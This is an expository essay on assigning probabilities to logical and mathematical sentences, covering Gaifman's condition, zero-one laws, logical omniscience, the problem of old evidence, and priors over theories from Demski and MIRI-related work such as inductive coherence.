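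Predictions about the next individual don't need the Gaifman condition. The probability of n F's in a row is the product of the successive predictions, and coherence alone keeps it at q or above. If q is 1/2, then in an unbroken run of F's the reasoner can give the next F a probability of 0.9 or less at most six times, because 0.9^7 is below 1/2. So Carnap's engineer, who cares only about the next bridge, can do without the condition, though someone who wants to believe the law needs it.

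### Infinitely long formulas

Scott and Krauss begin by observing that mathematicians already attach probabilities to expressions that look like formulas, such as "X is at least 0". Officially, the probability that X is at least 0 is the measure of a set of outcomes, but Scott and Krauss remark that only a pedant insists on putting it that way.

Scott and Krauss extended Gaifman's work to a language that allows conjunctions and disjunctions of countably many formulas. Such a language can express the claim that a coin lands heads half the time in the long run. No ordinary first-order sentence can express this claim in a language whose only symbols are H and names for the tosses. For any particular n, an ordinary sentence can express that between 49 and 51 per cent of the first n tosses are heads, by listing the permitted patterns and joining them with "or". Stating that the frequency stays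 in this range from some toss onwards requires an infinite conjunction over all later values of n and an infinite disjunction over the possible starting points. The full claim requires another infinite conjunction, over ever narrower ranges around one half.

Probabilities in the larger language are countably additive, so the probability of an infinite disjunction is the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. The language can also express "every individual is a1 or a2 or a3 or …", which ordinary first-order logic cannot express for an infinite list. If that sentence has probability 1, then "for all x, F(x)" is as probable as the infinite conjunction of its instances, and the Gaifman condition follows from countable additivity.

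Scott and Krauss also generalized the idea of a model. An ordinary model makes "a is F" true or false, while a probability model assigns it an event. The event for "a is F and b is F" is the intersection of the events for "a is F" and "b is F", and similar operations handle the other connectives and the quantifiers. A measure then gives each event its probability. The model needs events because the probabilities of two sentences don't determine the probability that both are true. If one fair coin toss decides both whether a is F and whether b is F, they are both F with probability 1/2, but if each has its own toss, the probability is 1/4. When the only probabilities are 0 and 1, a probability model amounts to an ordinary one.

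Still, Scott and Krauss doubted that assigning probabilities to formulas captures what is central to probability theory. There are grounds for this doubt, because much of the theory is about averages and sums of random variables, or about processes in continuous time. For such processes, even the claim that a path has no jumps concerns uncountably many moments.

Howson hoped to meet this difficulty with his 2009 proposal to go beyond formal languages. He valued the work of the 1960s for its parallel with deductive logic. A set of sentences is consistent if some model makes all of them true, and a sentence follows from the set if it is true in every such model. Similarly, a list of probabilities is consistent if some full probability assignment agrees with it, and its consequences are whatever holds in every such assignment. Howson wanted to keep these notions but give up even Scott and Krauss's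 language of infinitely long formulas. His proposal seems to lose the grammatical structure that Gaifman and Snir thought was the main reason for using sentences instead of sets.

### Is countable additivity a law of reason?

De Finetti did not accept countable additivity as a general rule. He thought a lottery with a ticket for every natural number could give each ticket the same chance. That chance would have to be 0, since any positive number, added up often enough, exceeds 1. Countable additivity and the Gaifman condition both rule out this lottery. In *Beyond Finite Additivity*, Howson (2024) stresses that de Finetti used countable additivity where he found it useful and objected only to imposing it in every case.

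One argument against the lottery uses bets. Someone who gives every ticket probability 0 should be willing to promise, for no payment, to pay 1 if ticket 1 wins, and to make the same promise for every other ticket. One ticket will win, so this person is certain to lose 1. Howson notes that countable additivity is exactly what protects a bettor from such losses, given the other axioms and provided that only a finite sum changes hands. De Finetti could reply that nobody makes infinitely many bets.

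Lester Dubins found a stranger consequence. Suppose somebody secretly tosses a fair coin and then picks a natural number. If the coin landed heads, the number is n with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it landed tails, the number comes from de Finetti's lottery. Every number has positive probability under heads and probability zero under tails, so anyone who learns the number becomes certain of heads. A reasoner therefore knows in advance that learning the number will make it certain of heads, yet it currently gives heads probability 1/2. Howson argues for a rule, much weaker than countable additivity, that blocks this result and also prohibits the lottery. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

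*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* defends countable additivity on more practical grounds. Some critics object that experience is always finite, so results about infinite limits have no practical use. Hutter and colleagues answer that such results are usually easier to prove first and sharpen later, and that countable additivity helps in finding good priors for finite use. These are reasonable grounds for assuming countable additivity in mathematics, but they don't show that a reasoner who rejects it is making a mistake.

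### Fair coins and certain answers

Gaifman's theorem applies to any coherent starting probabilities, including m†, in which a separate fair coin flip decides each atomic fact. Extending m† to quantified sentences gives every sentence that contains no names probability 0 or 1, so a reasoner who used it would have no doubts about general questions.

Suppose a language has just the relation "admires". Given any m individuals, a full description of how one more individual might be related to them and to itself settles 2m + 1 facts, so any given newcomer fits it with probability 1/2^(2m+1). There are infinitely many possible newcomers, each with separate coins, so with probability 1 at least one of them fits. Sentences of the form "whenever there are individuals like these, there is another who fits this description" therefore each have probability 1, and Gaifman collected them all into a theory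 T.

T is also complete. One can match the individuals of any two countable models of T one by one, going back and forth between the models, because T guarantees that a suitable partner always exists. The two models therefore have the same structure, and the same sentences are true in both. So T proves or refutes every sentence without names, and m† gives the sentence 1 if T proves it and 0 if T refutes it. A reasoner with this prior is certain that everyone admires someone and that nobody is admired by all, and is uncertain only about particular individuals, such as whether a admires b.

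Fagin (1976), in *Probabilities on Finite Models*, found a similar result for finite populations. He considered the fraction of all models with n individuals in which a given sentence is true, and showed that it tends to 0 or 1 as n grows if the sentence has no names or function symbols. This is the zero-one law for first-order logic, which Yuri Glebskii and colleagues had proved independently in 1969. The limits are the same as Gaifman's probabilities, although Gaifman never considered finite models.

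Fagin's proof bounds the chance that a sentence of T fails. One such sentence is "everyone admires somebody else who neither admires them back nor admires themselves". Among n people, each of the others fits this description for a given person with probability 1/8, so nobody fits it for that person with probability (7/8)^(n−1). The chance that at least one of the n people has nobody who fits is therefore at most n(7/8)^(n−1), which is about 7 per cent for 50 people and 0.02 per cent for 100, and tends to 0 as n grows. Any theorem of T follows from finitely many sentences of T, so its chance of failing also tends to 0.

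The restriction on symbols matters. If c is a name, "c is F" is true in half of the models of every size. If f is a function symbol, "f(x) is different from x for every x" is true in a fraction (1 − 1/n)^n of the models with n elements, which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. This fraction is also the chance that nobody draws their own name when n people each draw a name from a hat and put it back.

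Carnap proved that with one-place predicates the limits are 0 or 1 under m* too, even though m* gives uniform worlds extra weight. Fagin later proved that with relations m* has the same limits as m†. With relations, nearly every structure description contains the maximum number of state descriptions, n!, one for each way of assigning the names, so spreading the weight equally over structure descriptions is almost the same as spreading it equally over state descriptions.

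This undermines Carnap's reason for preferring m*, which was that it allows learning from experience. If the language contains even one relation, this advantage fades as the number of names grows. The probability that a and b both admire themselves, which fell when the language gained a third name, tends to 1/4, the value under m†. In a large population, learning that a admires herself therefore hardly changes the probability that b does.

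### Random worlds

In the 1990s Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller used the same way of counting models to reason from general knowledge. Their random-worlds method takes all the models with n individuals, keeps those that agree with what the reasoner knows, and finds the fraction in which another sentence is true. The degree of belief in that sentence is the limit of the fraction as n grows.

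Suppose the reasoner knows that about 90 per cent of birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. In each remaining model about nine birds in ten fly, and Tweety is equally likely to be any of the birds. The method also lets the margin in "about" shrink to zero, so the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.9. If the reasoner also knows that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguins fly, the degree of belief is 0. The method can turn statistics into beliefs about individuals, which a probability on first-order sentences alone does not do. The zero-one law doesn't apply to "Tweety flies", because that sentence contains a name.

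When the language has only one-place predicates, the method is closely related to the principle of maximum entropy that Nilsson used. Far more models have high-entropy proportions than low-entropy ones, so in a large population, most models consistent with the knowledge have proportions whose entropy is near the maximum that the knowledge permits.

With relations, the limit may not exist. Fagin gives an example in which the reasoner knows that everyone has exactly one partner, except possibly one person who is left out. The probability that nobody is left out is 1 when the number of people, n, is even and 0 when n is odd, so it alternates forever as n grows.

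The method also inherits m†'s inability to learn from samples. If the reasoner knows only that nine of ten observed birds flew, the method still assigns probability 1/2 to the eleventh flying. Someone has to supply the statement that about 90 per cent of all birds fly, and that statement would presumably come from a sample. Bacchus and his colleagues explored other priors to address this weakness.

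### Individuals without names

The Gaifman condition is plausible only if everything the law is about has a name. In a language with the single name a and no function symbols, "There is something other than a" is consistent, but its only named instance is "a is other than a", so the condition gives it probability 0. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* shows more generally that the Gaifman condition is incompatible with giving every satisfiable sentence a positive probability.

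One reply is to add names to the language. Any consistent sentence of a countable first-order language has a model with at most countably many individuals, so if the language has infinitely many unused names, every individual in that model can have one. The condition then no longer forces any consistent sentence of the original language to have probability 0. But this makes the learning result less useful, because the law's probability is sure to approach 1 only if the reasoner also checks the individuals with new names, and it may have no way of finding them. For example, if the exception to "everyone pays tax" is somebody missing from every register, adding a name for that person doesn't help the tax office find them.

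Hutter and colleagues require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some model of a special type. In these models, if two functions that the language can describe differ, they differ at some individual that the language can name. Any law that is false in such a model therefore has an exception that the language can name. They prove that some probabilities satisfy both this requirement and the Gaifman condition, and that these probabilities allow a reasoner to learn universal laws in the limit.

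Uncountable populations cause another problem. In 1964 Gaifman allowed any set of individuals, with a name for each, and required the probability of "there exists an x such that F(x)" to be the smallest number at least as large as the probability of every finite "or" sentence made from its instances. Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a line. Any finite collection of points has probability 0, so this rule gives "the dart lands at some point" probability 0, whereas ordinary probability theory gives it 1. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge that with uncountably many individuals the rule no longer reduces to countable additivity, and that it isn't clear how far the resulting probabilities match those that statisticians use.

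The objection is weakest in arithmetic, because every natural number has a numeral. First-order axioms for arithmetic still have models with extra "numbers" that no numeral names, but someone who asks whether Goldbach's conjecture is true is asking only about the ordinary numbers.

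## Why does coherence leave no room for doubt about mathematics?

In arithmetic, coherence rules out the probability of 1/10 that most people would give to the claim that the digit of π in decimal place 10^100 is 7. Given enough time, a program could compute the digit, and the finished computation could be written out as a proof. The axioms of arithmetic therefore prove the claim if it is true and its negation if it is false. A coherent reasoner that is certain of the axioms is also certain of every theorem, so it must give the claim probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

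If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a computation can confirm a counterexample, so the coherent reasoner gives it probability 0. If it is true and the axioms prove it, the reasoner gives it probability 1. Coherence allows a value in between only if the conjecture is true but has no proof from the axioms. The coherent reasoner is therefore uncertain only about sentences that its axioms cannot settle, whereas mathematicians are also uncertain about sentences they hope to prove.

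The Gaifman condition removes the remaining doubts. Each instance of Goldbach's conjecture can be checked by a finite computation, so it has probability 1 or 0, and so does every finite conjunction of instances. Under the Gaifman condition, the conjecture's probability is the limit of the probabilities of these conjunctions as more instances are included, so it must also be 1 or 0. Repeating the argument one quantifier at a time shows that every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0.

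### What the bookie is allowed to know

The main argument for coherence is Ramsey and de Finetti's Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner accepts at its own prices but that loses it money in every world, like the tickets on rain and getting wet. Coherent prices prevent this because the price of each ticket is its average payout over all worlds. Any finite set of bets therefore has an average result of 0, so it cannot lose in every world.

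Let the worlds be the models of the axioms of arithmetic, and suppose that the digit of π is 3. A reasoner who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 will pay 0.1 for a ticket on 7. That ticket pays nothing in any model of the axioms, so this single sale is a Dutch book by the definition. But the bookie has to know the digit to find this Dutch book. A bookie who sells all ten tickets without knowing the digit takes in 1 and pays out 1.

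A bookie who knew the winner of a horse race could also make a sure profit, but nobody would call the losing bettor irrational for that. As Ellery Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), the usual argument therefore assumes that the bookie knows no more than the reasoner about matters of fact. It does not limit what the bookie knows about logic and mathematics. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), calls this difference absurd. He thinks not knowing the least prime above a million (1,000,003) is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

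Finding a Dutch book takes some logic. In the earlier example about rain, it took only a four-row truth table, which it seems fair to expect a reasoner to have checked. For the digit of π, it takes more computing than anyone can do. The Dutch book argument is convincing for the rain example and much less so for the digit, but the definition of coherence applies equally to both.

### Thinking takes time and money

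The statistician Leonard Savage had done much to establish the theory of personal probability. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he wrote that to comply fully with the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking quotes the passage in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967).

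Suppose the prize for naming the digit is 10. A blind guess is worth 1 on average, so a sensible person would pay up to 9 to have the digit computed and would guess if the computation cost more. A coherent reasoner would pay nothing for this computation, or for any other whose result its axioms determine, because it is already certain of the result. The theory therefore doesn't help anyone decide when to stop calculating.

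Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. One difficulty is a regress, because deciding whether a calculation is worth its cost takes another calculation, which has its own cost. Savage did not say what probability the bettor should give the digit in the meantime.

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), I. J. Good had already suggested loosening the theory to let a reasoner's probabilities change through thought alone, without any new observation. For example, about one in every 230 numbers near 10^100 is prime, so 1/230 is a reasonable probability that a particular number N of that size is prime. If the reasoner then works out that N is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the probability rises to about 1/61.

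Good's account, which allows people to change their minds, describes what mathematicians do far better than coherence does. But it does not supply the probability of 1/230 that N is prime. That figure comes from a theorem about how common primes are and a decision to treat N as a typical number of its size. When no such theorem applies to an unproved sentence, Good leaves the probability to the reasoner's judgement.

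Garber considers a version of the idea that he calls the evolving probability model. When the reasoner learns that p entails q, it raises the probability of q given p to 1 and adjusts its other probabilities to become as coherent as it can. Garber objects that there are too many ways to adjust. Suppose that p has probability 0.5 and "p and q" has probability 0.4. After the discovery the two probabilities must be equal, but the reasoner can lower the first to 0.4, raise the second to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6. So the same discovery can lower the probability of p, leave it unchanged or raise it.

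### Binding a reasoner only to what it knows

Hacking's own repair keeps the form of the probability axioms but replaces logical possibility with what he calls personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. The reasoner is then required to give probability 1 only to sentences it knows are true. It is required to add the probabilities of φ and ψ to get that of "φ or ψ" only if it knows that they cannot both be true.

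This helps only if people don't automatically know the consequences of what they know. In Hacking's account, someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know that this form of inference is valid, yet not know q because they have never drawn the inference. If people automatically knew such consequences, anyone who knew the axioms and the rules of proof would know every theorem, and logical omniscience would return. Hacking also has to assign probabilities to sentences rather than to propositions, because philosophers usually count logically equivalent sentences as expressing one proposition, which could not have two different probabilities.

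He changes the Dutch book argument accordingly, allowing only bookies who know no more than the reasoner about either facts or mathematics. Someone who gives each possible value of an unknown digit of π a probability of 1/10 is then safe from a Dutch book until they learn the digit. Logical induction also restricts the bookie, but by computing power rather than knowledge.

Eells thinks this goes too far. A bookie who knows no more than the reasoner will not notice an incoherence in the reasoner's prices that the reasoner has missed, so in effect Hacking requires only that reasoners not know they are incoherent. This standard is easier to meet the less a person thinks. Someone who gives "A and B" probability 0.3 and "B and A" probability 0.2 meets it as long as they have never compared the two.

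Requiring coherence only with known facts also does little to narrow down the probability of an unproved sentence. Anyone who knows that exactly one of the ten digits is in decimal place 10^100 must make the ten probabilities add up to 1. They may still give 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the others, without any reason to favor 7.

### Old evidence

Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) gave philosophers of science a reason to study this problem themselves, rather than leave it to mathematicians and assume logical omniscience as a harmless simplification. Scientists often support a new theory with facts they have long known. In 1915 Einstein argued for his equations of gravitation by showing that they explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

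On the usual Bayesian account, evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if P(h given e) is greater than P(h). But if e is already certain, P(e) = 1 and P(h and e) = P(h), so P(h given e) equals P(h). On this account, the orbit of Mercury could not have confirmed Einstein's theory of general relativity, because the orbit was already known.

Garber splits the problem of old evidence in two. One part concerns people today who have known both the theory and the evidence for years and still consider the evidence good support for the theory. He suggests asking how much learning the evidence would have raised their confidence in the theory if they had not already known it. Eells replies that such questions may have no answer, since some theories would never have existed without the evidence, and a scientist might be dead today if knowing the evidence had not once saved his life. Eells instead counts something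 as evidence for a theory if learning it once raised the person's confidence in the theory.

The other part concerns Einstein in 1915, whose confidence actually rose. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned something new, that his equations entailed the orbit. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this as soon as he wrote the equations down and reflected it in their initial probability. Old evidence is thus a problem only if reasoners are assumed to know all logic.

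To let a coherent reasoner make such a discovery, Garber gives up the idea of one language in which scientists can express everything. He compares his alternative to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. The scientist enters "h entails e" as a single unit, like "it will rain", with its internal structure hidden. Each way of making these units true or false is a possible world. Since "h entails e" is true in some worlds and false in others, a reasoner can give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1 without being exposed to a Dutch book.

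Garber adds one rule to make the new unit behave like entailment. If A is true and "A entails B" is true, B must be true as well, so any world that breaks this pattern gets probability 0. Here is his own example, with e certain:

| h | h entails e | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.1 |
| false | false | 0.5 |

At first h has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. After learning that h entails e, the reasoner keeps only the first and third rows, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The evolving probability model changes nothing in this case, because P(e given h) is already 1. Garber's method does change the probabilities, and it determines every new one from the old ones.

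But the old probabilities can be almost anything. Garber proves that for nearly any h and e, and any starting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for h and for "h entails e", infinitely many assignments obey his rule and make the discovery that h entails e raise the probability of h. Other assignments that obey the rule make the discovery lower it. If the four rows have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, both starting probabilities are still 0.4, but the probability of h falls to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Garber's proof that Einstein's confidence could rise answers Glymour's claim that it could not. Whether it should have risen depends on probabilities that Garber's theory does not supply, and he leaves it to historians to check whether scientists had suitable ones.

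Richard Jeffrey tried in 1983 to show that learning that a hypothesis h entails known evidence e should raise one's confidence in h. His proof assumes that learning only that h either entails e or entails "not e" would not lower that confidence. Eells gives a case where this assumption fails. Suppose h has probability 0.6 and the reasoner thinks it equally likely that h entails e and that h entails "not e". Since e is certain, h must be false if it entails "not e". Learning only that h entails one or the other therefore lowers the probability of h to at most 1/2, even though learning that h entails e might raise it to 0.9.

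Eells doubts that there is any general rule. Jeffrey himself imagined a theory of acupuncture that turned out to entail the correct value for the gravitational red shift of light. Discovering this ought to lower our confidence in the theory, because a theory of acupuncture that entails facts about gravity probably contains a contradiction and therefore entails everything.

Later philosophers extended Garber's approach to theories that explain the old evidence without strictly entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the versions published in 2015 by Sprenger and by Hartmann and Fitelson are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), rejects the approach entirely and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory can solve the problem. If he is right, old evidence is no reason to give up logical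 omniscience. Our uncertainty about the digit of π would still be a reason, since it doesn't depend on how evidence supports scientific theories.

### Where to draw the line

Eells also objects that Garber requires both too much logic and too little. The calculator must give probability 1 to every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true in all rows of its truth table. With 100 basic units the table has 2^100 rows, and nobody knows a shortcut that works quickly in every case. Yet if somebody has entered "for all x, if F(x) then F(x)" as a single unit, the calculator may give it a probability below 1, even though any beginner can see that it is true. With a richer logic, the same problem arises for other sentences, since every logic has some truths that are extremely complicated and leaves out others that are trivial.

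He concludes that the line between what a reasoner must know and what it may doubt should depend on how complex the logical facts are, or that rationality should come in degrees according to where the line falls. He does not develop a measure of complexity.

Gaifman proposed something like this in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), which the alignment researcher Abram Demski later drew on. Gaifman chooses a finite set of sentences and requires coherence only for deductions that use only sentences from that set. If φ has such a proof, it must have probability 1. If every proof of φ uses a sentence outside the set, the reasoner may doubt φ. A proof that never repeats a line cannot have more lines than the set has sentences, so a program can find all the deductions that count.

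Suppose the stock contains the ten claims about the digit of π and a short proof that exactly one of them is true, but not the long computation that settles which. The ten probabilities must then add up to 1. They can be 1/10 each, but they can also be 0.91 for 7 and 0.01 for each of the others. If the computation is added to the stock, one of the ten must rise to 1 and the others must fall to 0. This is a more precise version of Good's idea that thought alone can change a probability, and it avoids Hacking's reward for not thinking, because the stock determines what the reasoner has to notice.

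One might get the number from Carnap instead. Mathematicians have computed trillions of digits of π, and each of the ten digits makes up about a tenth of them. If we treat decimal places as individuals and digits as ten kinds, any rule in Carnap's continuum with a moderate λ gives each digit a probability very close to 1/10 of appearing in the next uncomputed place. But the rule uses only how often each digit has appeared, not the order. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the block 142857 forever, so after a long run of its digits the rule gives 8 a probability of about 1/6 in place 10^100. Since 10^100 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, and the fourth digit of the block is 8, anyone who notices the pattern can be certain within a minute that the digit is 8.

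## How did the first priors over theories in alignment research work?

In the expansion of 1/7, the digit in place n + 6 equals the digit in place n for every n. Carnap's rule misses this pattern, but it can be stated in one sentence, so a prior that gives every consistent sentence positive probability will give the pattern positive probability. Abram Demski defined such a prior in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) by generating theories at random.

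Demski modeled his prior on the universal semimeasure, Solomonoff's prior over sequences of bits. If a computer that can run any program is given coin tosses as its program, the semimeasure of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with that sequence. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of tossing it, so simple patterns, which short programs can produce, get more weight. If we numbered the sentences of a language and let bit n record whether sentence n is true, the semimeasure would still give "not A" some probability after we learned A, because it takes no account of what the bits stand for. Demski therefore built the logic into the random process.

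### Drawing a theory sentence by sentence

A random grammar produces the sentences. It picks one symbol after another with fixed probabilities, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. The theory then grows as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence from the grammar.
3. If it contradicts the sentences already on the list, discard it. Otherwise add it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

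P(S) is the chance that S ends up on the list.

For a toy case, suppose that the grammar can produce only five sentences, "A and B", A, "not A", B and "not B", and that each draw is equally likely to give any of them. The probability of A depends on which comes first:

| First sentence drawn | Chance that A ends up on the list |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| not A | 0 |
| B | 2/3 |
| not B | 1/2 |

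If B comes first, three sentences can still settle A. "A and B" and A itself make A true, and "not A" makes it false, so A has a 2/3 chance of being true. If "not B" comes first, "A and B" is no longer allowed, so A and "not A" have equal chances. The average of the five rows is 19/30, or about 0.63.

P(A) is above 1/2 because the stock contains an extra sentence that implies A and no extra sentence that implies "not A", not because of any evidence. If we add "not A and not B" to the stock, P(A) returns to 1/2. Carnap's probabilities depended on the choice of predicates, and Demski's depend on the grammar as well. In his grammar, a sentence's negation is always longer than the sentence itself, so the negation comes up less often.

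The toy prior also supports some learning. A and B are both true with probability 14/30, so learning B raises the probability of A from 19/30 to 14/19, or about 0.74.

The resulting probabilities are coherent. A contradiction can never be added to the list, so its probability is 0. A theorem never contradicts anything on the list, so it is certain to be added eventually, and its probability is 1. If φ and ψ are equivalent and φ is on the list, any sentence that contradicts ψ also contradicts φ and cannot be added. So ψ is eventually added too, and φ and ψ have the same probability.

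The remaining rule is that P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). At every stage the list is compatible with ψ, with "not ψ" or with both, so the process eventually adds one of them. A list that contains φ therefore ends up containing exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". The infinite process produces a complete and consistent theory, and P is a probability measure over such theories.

### Estimating the probabilities

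No program can carry out step 3, because no program can tell for every list of sentences whether it contains a contradiction. To estimate P(A), Demski's approximation draws sentences as before, but after each draw it spends only t steps looking for a contradiction, and it removes the new sentence if it finds one. Once A or "not A" is on the list, it records which it was, clears the list, increases t and starts again.

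Demski proves that the share of runs ending in A approaches P(A). Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so a long enough search finds it. As t grows, runs with an undetected contradiction become rare, while the frequency of consistent runs doesn't change.

P is therefore computably approximable, but it is not computable. The probability of a consistent sentence S is at least the probability that S is drawn first, which a program can calculate from the grammar. A contradictory sentence has probability 0. A program that could calculate P(S) accurately enough could then separate the consistent sentences from the contradictory ones, which is impossible in general.

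Demski hoped that the unfinished estimates would resemble how people reason about conjectures. If the proof of a general law is too long to find in time t, the procedure treats the law like a sentence with no proof. The law's estimated probability then tends to rise as more of its instances turn out to be true. He adds that making this precise requires further assumptions about the approximation.

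Demski also concedes that positive instances, however many, do not drive the law's probability to 1, because a prior that gives every consistent sentence a positive probability cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition. Let S be the sentence "0 is F; whenever n is F, so is n + 1; and something is not F". S implies that every number with a numeral is F, but it is consistent because the exception can lack a numeral. Positive instances never lower the probability of S, so the probability of "everything is F" cannot approach 1. Demski remarks that this fits the meaning of first-order sentences but seems undesirable in other cases. He and Will Sawin later proved a theorem about the drawbacks of doing better.

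Demski also compared his prior with Solomonoff's by encoding bit sequences as sentences. Because a theory's consequences do not come out in a convenient order, he considered a variant of Solomonoff's semimeasure that lets programs print the bits of a sequence in any order and drops programs that contradict themselves. He conjectured, but did not prove, that reaching a conclusion with either this variant or his own prior never takes more than a fixed multiple of the evidence required with the other.

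### Ninety per cent of 10^100 claims

In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on AI alignment, held a workshop partly about priors for mathematics. Jeremy Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, wrote up the results. He considers a mathematician who keeps only a finite set of sentences in mind, much as in Gaifman's proposal of 2004, and lists four properties that the participants wanted:

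- A program can calculate the prior, and can quickly approximate the effect of accepting a new axiom.
- As the set of sentences grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences joined the set.
- A sentence of length l has probability at least 1/2^l, unless coherence forces it to be 0.
- If the mathematician learns that 90 per cent of a long series of claims are true, each claim in the series gets a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires something else.

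Hahn found that Demski's prior had the second and third properties. A program could calculate it for a finite set, but probably not quickly. Paul Christiano, one of the participants, had noticed that the prior seemed to lack the fourth property.

Suppose a reasoner accepts that exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 claims, F(1), F(2) and so on, are true, and that the claims have no other logical connection between them. Suppose also that each claim is as likely to come up as its negation. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for every claim it reaches. After about 2 × 10^99 claims, it has made 10^99 of them false, which is the most that the 90 per cent figure allows, so all the remaining claims must be true.

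The process tends to reach short claims first, while it is still deciding claims by coin toss. F(1) therefore gets a probability of about 0.5, rather than the 0.9 it would get if the process reached the claims in a random order. F(c) also gets about 0.5, where c is the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of π times 7^(7^(7^7)), because c has a short description even though nobody can work it out. A reasoner with this prior expects about half of the briefly describable claims to be false, although only a tenth of all the claims are.

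The same thing happens on a small scale if exactly one of the claims a, b and c is true. If a fair coin decides a first, and a second coin decides b when a comes out false, then a gets probability 1/2 and b and c get 1/4 each, although nothing about a justifies the difference.

Conditioning on the new information, rather than adding it to the list before tossing coins, solves the problem for three claims but does not help much for 10^100. With three claims, the reasoner starts with all eight combinations of truth values and keeps the three in which exactly one claim is true. If the eight were equally likely, each claim then gets probability 1/3. With 10^100 claims, the chance that fair coins make exactly 90 per cent of them true is less than 1 in 2^(5 × 10^99). The sentence stating that exactly 90 per cent are true is fairly short, so the process is far more likely to draw it early than to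 reach 90 per cent by coin tosses. Nearly all the theories that survive conditioning are therefore ones in which that sentence, or another that implies it, came before most of the coin tosses.

Some of those other sentences weaken the example. One is "F(n) is true exactly when n is not a multiple of 10", which is also short, implies the 90 per cent, and makes F(c) true unless c ends in 0. Hahn's figure of 0.5 ignores such patterns, so it is only a rough estimate. Still, the fourth property requires a probability of 0.9, and nothing in the process pushes it to that value.

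The participants discussed three remedies, none of them worked out in full:

- Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment that maximizes a quantity like entropy, with more weight on short sentences. He thought this might be easier to compute.
- The reasoner could learn that a claim drawn at random, with short claims more likely, is true with probability 0.9. Most of the short claims would then have to be true. However, the language has no way to refer to the probabilities of the draw, so it would need new symbols and new rules for them. Hahn thought this the most promising idea for the 90 per cent problem.
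- The process could draw groups of sentences and favor compact descriptions. If 90 per cent of a series of claims are true, a good code can record all their truth values with less than half a bit per claim. Hahn considered this less promising.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) modified Demski's prior so that each draw produces a program. The process starts from a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Each program is a string of random bits run on a universal computer, as in Solomonoff's prior, and its output is read as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. The process adds the whole list to the theory if the list is consistent with the theory so far, and otherwise discards the whole list.

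The new prior is coherent for the same reason as the old one. If a program of k bits prints only the sentence φ, and φ is consistent with the axioms, the probability of φ is at least 1/2^k. The main advantage of the new prior is that a short program can add infinitely many sentences at once. Suppose such a program prints true statements about the results of long computations. These statements never contradict the axioms, so once the process draws the program, all of them join the theory, including those whose proofs nobody has had time to find.

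Convergence to a coherent limit guarantees very little about the probabilities at any finite stage. An approximation could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it found a proof, then jump to 1. For a statement about a computation, it might not give a sensible probability until the computation had finished.

Inductive coherence, the stronger requirement that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, applies to the approximations M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. Its central condition is about three series of sentences that a program can print quickly, producing the nth sentence within a time that grows like some fixed power of n. If the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, the probabilities that M_n gives them must add up to a total that approaches 1. (Two further conditions require that contradictions tend to 0, and that probabilities settle down along a quickly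 printable series in which each sentence implies the next.)

If a program f, given n, prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever, then the sentences "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "neither" form such a triple. An inductively coherent method must therefore learn to give "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" probabilities that add up to at most about 1, even when it cannot yet run f(n). If a program can quickly print a series of theorems, M_n must give the nth theorem a probability that tends to 1, even if the proofs grow much faster than the series. The limit of the approximations is also coherent, because the conditions apply to a series that repeats the same sentence forever.

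To meet this requirement, Garrabrant and colleagues approximate the modified prior in stages. Stage n uses the first n axioms and 2^n random bit strings. It runs each string as a program for 2^n steps and discards the output if a proof of length up to 2^n shows a contradiction. It also rejects a set of sentences when some sentence φ and its negation each lead to a contradiction within that length, because the theory might then be unable to accept either one.

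A program that prints a series of theorems has some fixed length, so 2^n draws are almost certain to include it once n is large, and its output passes the checks. The guarantee is in terms of the stage n, not computing time, and calculating a single value of M_n may take exponential time or longer.

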